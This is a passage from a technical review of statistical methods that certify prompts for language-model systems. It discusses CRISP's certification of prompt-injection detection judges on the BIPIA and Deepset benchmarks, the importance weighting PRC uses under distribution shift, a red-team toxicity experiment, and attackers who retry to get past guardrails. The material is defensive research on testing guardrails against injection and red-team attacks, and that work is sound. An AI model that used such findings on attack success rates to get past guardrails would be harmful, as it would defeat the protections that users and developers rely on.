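| GPT-4o-mini | BIPIA | 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BIPIA | 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.86 |
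| GPT-4o-mini | BIPIA | 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.88 | 0.20 / 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Deepset | 0.10 | – | 0.02 / 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Deepset | 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.97 | 0.13 / 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Deepset | 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | BIPIA | 0.10 | – | 0.01 / 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | BIPIA | 0.20 | – | 0.14 / 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | BIPIA | 0.30 | 0.17 / 0.86 | 0.18 / 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Deepset | 0.10 | – | 0.04 / 0.94 |
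| GPT-5.4-mini | Deepset | 0.20 | 0.09 / 0.99 | 0.05 / 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Deepset | 0.30 | 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 1.00 |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. The fixed pool yielded no certified prompt in 4 of the 12 settings, whereas CRISP found one in all 12. But in the eight settings where both succeeded, CRISP allowed more benign requests than the fixed pool in one and fewer in three. In the worst case, with GPT-4o-mini on BIPIA at a limit of 0.10, CRISP blocked 42% of benign requests, compared with 16% for the fixed pool.

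The empty sets seem to have more than one cause. Deepset's certification data contain only 149 attacks. After the correction for 20 prompts, a prompt can pass the 0.10 limit only if it misses at most 5 of them, or 3.4%, so good prompts may fail for lack of data. BIPIA has 903 certification attacks, and a prompt can pass the 0.20 limit while missing about 16% of them. None of the 20 prompts for GPT-5.4-mini passed, probably because GEPA optimises average accuracy without prioritising missed attacks. When Jawad and colleagues ran GEPA on its own for this judge, the resulting prompt missed 40% of BIPIA attacks and allowed 95% of benign requests.

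They also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA with GPT-4o-mini. CRISP certified a prompt on 49 splits at a limit of 0.20 and on all 50 at 0.30, and the test risk never exceeded the limit. The average missed-attack rates were 0.09 and 0.15, about half the limits. The guarantee required the risk to stay within the limit on only 90% of draws, so the bounds are conservative, which accounts for some of the blocked benign requests.

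PIGuard, a classifier built to detect prompt injection, missed 15% of BIPIA attacks and allowed 86% of benign requests, close to CRISP's result with GPT-4o-mini at the 0.20 limit. Jawad and colleagues point out that their prompts have a guarantee that PIGuard lacks. But a developer could also certify PIGuard using the same certification data, with no correction for multiple tests because it is a single fixed classifier.

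### How CRISP keeps its guarantee

The Bonferroni correction assumes that the list of prompts was complete before anyone looked at the certification data. If a developer shows a rewriter the exact result for prompt 1 before prompt 2 is written, prompt 2 depends on those data. After many rounds, the rewriter may have found wording that happens to work well against these attacks but does worse against new ones.

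The guarantee would hold only if the correction covered every prompt the search might have produced had the results been different. With 903 attacks, the number of misses can be anything from 0 to 903, so there could be 904 different second prompts and 904² different third prompts. By the fortieth prompt, Hoeffding's margin for such a list would be about 0.39, larger than any of the limits in the study.

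A reusable holdout solves this by limiting how much information about the certification data reaches the search. Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, including Toniann Pitassi, who later co-wrote the PRC paper, published the idea in *Science* in 2015. CRISP uses a later version called Guess-and-Check. It first computes an upper bound on a new prompt's risk from the training attacks, which are available to the rewriter. If this bound is above α, the prompt fails and the certification data isn't used. Otherwise, Guess-and-Check computes a second bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, it becomes the prompt's certificate, and the search receives only the result that the check succeeded. If not, the search receives the rounded miss rate on the certification data, and the tests for later prompts become stricter.

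These limited answers allow far fewer possible sequences of prompts, and CRISP divides δ among all of them. The first check may fail with probability 0.037. If the checks succeed, the second may fail with probability 0.009 and the third with probability 0.004. The third limit is already stricter than the 0.005 allowed for each prompt in the fixed pool.

The rising standard probably explains much of CRISP's overblocking at the 0.10 limit. Deepset has only 58 training attacks, and after four checks even a prompt that catches all of them can no longer pass the first stage. CRISP therefore has to find a passing prompt early and favours prompts that miss almost no attacks. A long search may not be necessary, though. In a separate run on BIPIA with GPT-5.4-mini and a limit of 0.20, the starting prompt failed but the first rewrite passed. The share of benign requests allowed rose from 50% after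 one round to 83% after ten, and 30 further rounds did not change the selected prompt.

CRISP uses only the attacks in the certification data during its search and keeps the benign requests for the final choice. Jawad and colleagues can therefore prove that the chosen prompt is not much less useful than the best certified one, which PRC does not prove. On BIPIA, the gap is at most about 12 percentage points for either method, with a further 10% chance that this bound fails.

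When the fixed pool returned any prompts, it often did as well as CRISP or better, so a developer could try the pool first and run CRISP only if the pool returns none. The overall guarantee still holds if each method gets half of δ and CRISP's starting prompt does not depend on the results for the pool.

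## When deployment queries differ from the validation data

PRC's guarantee requires validation queries from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Zollo and colleagues extend it to a case where the distributions differ, using the example of a hospital that wants a language model to summarise doctors' notes. The hospital can get another hospital's notes with human-written summaries. These are the source data, and comparing the model's summaries with the human ones gives a loss for each note. The hospital also has its own recent notes, the target data, but these have no human-written summaries, so it cannot compute losses on them. The mix of diagnoses may also differ between the two sets, for instance if one contains more flu and the other more heat exhaustion.

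The extension assumes covariate shift, so the distribution of loss for any given note must be the same at both hospitals. A change of season fits this assumption, but a change in what doctors want does not. For example, if this hospital expects every summary to list medication doses and the other did not, the same summary of the same note should get a different loss at each hospital.

Suppose that 10% of source notes and 40% of target notes concern flu. A flu note then has an importance weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4, and any other note has a weight of 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67. If the model fails on 20% of flu notes and 2% of the others, its failure rate is 3.8% on the source notes and 9.2% on the target notes. With enough source notes, PRC would certify a 5% limit on the failure rate, which the deployed system would exceed.

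### From importance weights to a risk bound

Developers usually have to estimate the weights from the text of the queries. Zollo and colleagues do this with a method that Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) developed in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* for image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and that paper's guarantee has the same two-number form as PRC's.

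The developer trains a classifier to tell source queries from target queries. If the training data has equal numbers of each, a query that the classifier gives a 20% probability of being from the source has an estimated weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. These estimates can be inaccurate, so the developer uses them only to sort the queries into a few bins. The developer then computes binomial confidence intervals for the shares of all source queries and of all target queries that fall in each bin. The lower end of a bin's weight interval is the lower bound on its target share divided by the upper bound on its source share, and the upper end is the upper bound on its target share divided by the lower bound on its source share. With probability at least 1 − δ_w, the intervals contain the true weights of all queries.

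Rejection sampling then turns the source data into a sample that resembles the target. For each source query x, the developer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the query if the number is at most ŵ(x)/b, where ŵ(x) is the midpoint of the weight interval and b is at least as large as every ŵ(x). With 5,000 source notes and b = 4, the developer keeps all 500 flu notes and about 750 of the 4,500 others. Flu then makes up about 40% of the roughly 1,250 remaining notes, as it does at the hospital. In general, about 1/b of the queries remain, so one rare type of query with a weight of 50 would leave only about 2% of the data.

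The developer builds a confidence band from the losses on these queries as usual. The band gives a lower bound on the cumulative distribution function F under the distribution that the estimated weights imply, which may differ from the target. The developer therefore lowers the bound everywhere by ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the width of the widest weight interval and must be less than 1. The lowered curve gives bounds on VaR, CVaR and the other risks in the same way as before.

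The band fails with probability at most δ and the weight intervals with probability at most δ_w, so the probability that either fails is at most δ + δ_w. With several candidate prompts, the developer has to divide δ among them but not δ_w, because the weights depend on the queries and not on the prompt.

### Checking the correction

Both published versions of the paper give the lowered curve as min{F̃ − ε/(1 − ε), 0}, where F̃ is the band's lower bound. The minimum is never above 0, so it would guarantee only that at least 0% of responses have a loss below any given value. Zollo and colleagues evidently meant the maximum, which replaces negative values with 0.

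The correction is also about twice as large as it needs to be. To see this, fix a loss value t and let a be the true share of target responses with a loss of at most t. Let h(x) = ŵ(x) − w*(x) be the error in the estimated weight of query x, where w*(x) is the true weight. Split the average of h over the source distribution into two parts: u from responses with a loss of at most t, and v from all the others. Since the true weights average 1, the estimated weights put a share (a + u)/(1 + u + v) of responses at or below t. This differs from the true share by

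(a + u)/(1 + u + v) − a = ((1 − a)u − av)/(1 + u + v).

If no weight is wrong by more than η, then |u| + |v| is at most η. The numerator is then at most η in absolute value and the denominator is at least 1 − η, so the two shares differ by at most η/(1 − η). Zollo and colleagues in effect use η = ε, which is correct for an estimate anywhere in the interval. The midpoint of the interval is within ε/2 of the true weight, so using it as the estimate allows η = ε/2 and gives the smaller correction ε/(2 − ε).

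The printed guarantee is slightly too strong for two other reasons. Park and colleagues use a one-sided bound at each end of a binomial interval but count the chance of failure only once. Their proof therefore supports a failure probability of 2δ_w, which the developer can reduce to δ_w by halving the failure probability allowed at each end. PRC's proof also treats the estimated weights as fixed before rejection sampling begins, which strictly requires separate sets of source queries for estimating the weights and building the band. Both problems probably matter little with tens of thousands of queries.

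### What the correction costs

Lowering the curve by ε/(1 − ε) has the same effect as assuming that this fraction of responses has the worst possible loss, 1. Even without sampling error in the band, a median bound is below 1 only if ε/(1 − ε) is less than 0.5, so ε must be below 1/3. For a VaR bound at β = 0.925 to be below 1, ε must be below about 0.07. CVaR is even more sensitive to ε. With ε = 0.01, its bound at β = 0.925 is at least 0.13 even if every observed loss is 0.

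Large weights make a small ε hard to achieve, because ε is an absolute width. In the hospital example, an ε of 0.07 requires knowing the flu weight of 4 to within about 1% in either direction. The table gives the approximate number of notes needed from each hospital to get any median or VaR bound below 1. It assumes δ_w = 0.05 and two bins, flu and other, with the same weight for every note in a bin.

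| Risk | Printed correction: ε below | Notes needed | Midpoint correction: ε below | Notes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.33 | 52,000 | 0.67 | 13,000 |
| VaR, β = 0.925 | 0.07 | 1.2 million | 0.14 | 295,000 |

Much of this looseness comes from using the widest interval to correct the entire curve. Park and colleagues instead use the worst combination of weights within the intervals, giving each example the model got wrong the highest weight in its interval and every other example the lowest.

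A developer can use the same idea for a VaR limit at β = 0.925, which requires that at most 7.5% of responses have a loss above α, by counting each response above α as an error. With 5,000 notes from each hospital, the flu weight lies between about 3.5 and 4.6, so ε is above 1 and PRC's correction gives no bound. But if 5% of the responses in each group are errors, the worst combination of weights gives an error rate of about 5.8%. Allowing for sampling error in the roughly 1,000 notes that remain after rejection sampling raises this to about 7.1%, which is below the 7.5% limit, so the prompt passes. Park and colleagues' method is therefore probably the better choice for a single VaR limit.

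### The red-team experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested the extension on a single prompt for their Flan-T5-XXL chatbot. The source data were 40,000 scored queries from the Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset. The target data were 38,961 queries from Anthropic's Red Team dataset, in which people tried to elicit harmful replies. The researchers treated these queries as unscored and sought to bound the median toxicity of the replies to them. They set δ and δ_w to 0.05 each, for a stated confidence of 90%.

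The bound from the source data alone was 0.00078, slightly below the median of 0.00083 that Zollo and colleagues measured on held-out red-team queries, so it failed. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was about 19 times the measured value. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that it is not tight, but point out that it would still satisfy a limit of 0.025. A single run cannot show whether the bound would hold in 90% of draws. A limit on the median also leaves half of the replies unconstrained, including the worst ones, which are the main concern for a developer who tests a chatbot on red-team queries.

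The paper does not report ε, but a rough calculation shows how such a gap could arise. Suppose there were 35,000 queries of each kind, and one of the five bins held 20% of the source queries and 60% of the red-team queries. The weight in that bin would be 3, ε would be about 0.23, and the correction would be about 0.30. The median bound would then be roughly the 81st percentile of the losses left after rejection sampling.

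Scoring the target queries directly avoids the correction. Zollo and colleagues could have done this, since they had to score red-team replies to measure the median. A correction of 0.30 is as large as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin for about 17 scored queries, so a very small scored sample might have given an equally good bound.

Zollo and colleagues say scores may be missing because human annotation is expensive or because the queries are too objectionable for annotators or other models to score. Objectionable queries should rarely be a problem for a scorer like Detoxify, which reads only the reply. Expense justifies not having people rate 39,000 replies, but a few dozen ratings may be enough. For one prompt, the highest loss among 39 randomly chosen target queries is a 95% upper bound on the VaR at β = 0.925. A hospital that can get doctors to summarise a few hundred of its own notes should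 probably do that instead of reweighting another hospital's data.

### Assumptions about the queries

Every kind of target query must also occur in the source data. If the hospital starts to see a new disease, reweighting old notes cannot show how well the model summarises notes about it. A bin that contains target notes but no source notes has no finite upper limit on its weight, so the developer would notice the problem. But if the classifier puts notes about the new disease in the same bin as flu notes, the method uses the flu notes in their place without warning.

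The counts also give only the average weight in each bin, while the theorem requires an interval for the weight of every query. Suppose a bin of flu notes has an average weight of 4, but children's notes have a weight of 10 and adults' notes 2.5. Children's notes then make up half of the hospital's flu notes but only a fifth of those in the reweighted sample. If the model summarises children's notes badly, the bound may be too low.

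Park and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the densities of source and target queries are nearly constant within each bin. A parameter E sets how much they may vary. Smooth densities satisfy the assumption if the bins are small enough, but the number of bins needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the queries, have hundreds. In practice, Park and colleagues use 10 bins based on the classifier's scores. They acknowledge that estimating E is generally intractable and set it to 0.001. Zollo and colleagues use 5 bins and set E to 0.00001, but the densities very probably vary more than that within such broad bins.

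Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, proved that without one, prediction sets with a finite-sample guarantee are nearly useless. With a permitted error rate of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, such a set would have to include almost any possible answer at least 85% of the time. The result probably carries over to PRC, because the miss rate of a prediction set is a mean loss. Qiu and colleagues instead give a guarantee that holds only as the sample becomes very large. PRC's extension keeps the finite-sample guarantee but is no longer fully distribution-free. It assumes something about the queries, though still nothing about the shape of the loss distribution.

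The rough bins worked well in Park and colleagues' own tests, which covered nine shifts between sets of images with an error limit of 10%. Ignoring the shift led to an average error rate of up to 36%. With weight intervals, the average was between 4.9% and 7.8% for every shift. With a single estimate for each weight, it was slightly above the limit for three of the nine shifts. However, these results are for error rates on images, and Park and colleagues did not use PRC's correction.

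The target queries must also represent the queries seen in deployment. The hospital's January notes do not represent its July notes, so a seasonal shift can invalidate the bound again. A bound for the Red Team dataset covers queries like those its contributors wrote. Zollo and colleagues point out that an easily anticipated attack distribution would not really be adversarial.

If the developer can name the groups whose shares will change, it may be safer to certify each group separately. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied models that answer a question only when an uncertainty score is below a threshold. When the mix of groups shifted, using a single threshold for all questions violated the risk limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a threshold for each group, with a Bonferroni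 correction, eliminated violations for two of three models in 500 random splits of a science benchmark, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

PRC can certify groups in a similar way. If at most 7.5% of losses exceed α both among flu notes and among all other notes, the same holds for any mixture of the two. The developer doesn't need weights, but does need enough scored notes of each kind. The same reasoning works for the mean, but not for CVaR or the Gini coefficient, which can be higher for a mixture than for either group alone.

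### Changes to the system and repeated attacks

Reweighting adjusts for a different mix of queries, but not for a change in how the system responds to a given query, such as a model update or a new prompt template. After such a change, the developer has to recalibrate on replies from the changed system. Salem and colleagues included a prompt change in their tests and report that targeted recalibration can restore their method's guarantees afterwards.

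In PRC, a prompt with a new template is a new candidate, and the old bound does not apply to it. The developer has to generate and score replies again, but can reuse the validation queries unless someone wrote the template in response to earlier results on them. The same applies after a model update. The developer should then retest every candidate, because a prompt that failed with the old model may pass with the new one.

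Attackers who can retry are another problem, because PRC bounds the risk of a single reply to a randomly drawn query. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker with 14 attempts would succeed at least once more than half the time. When Jawad and colleagues simulated repeated attempts to get past guardrails, a prompt certified at their strictest limit resisted them much better than prompts from ordinary optimisers, but no certificate covered repeated attacks.
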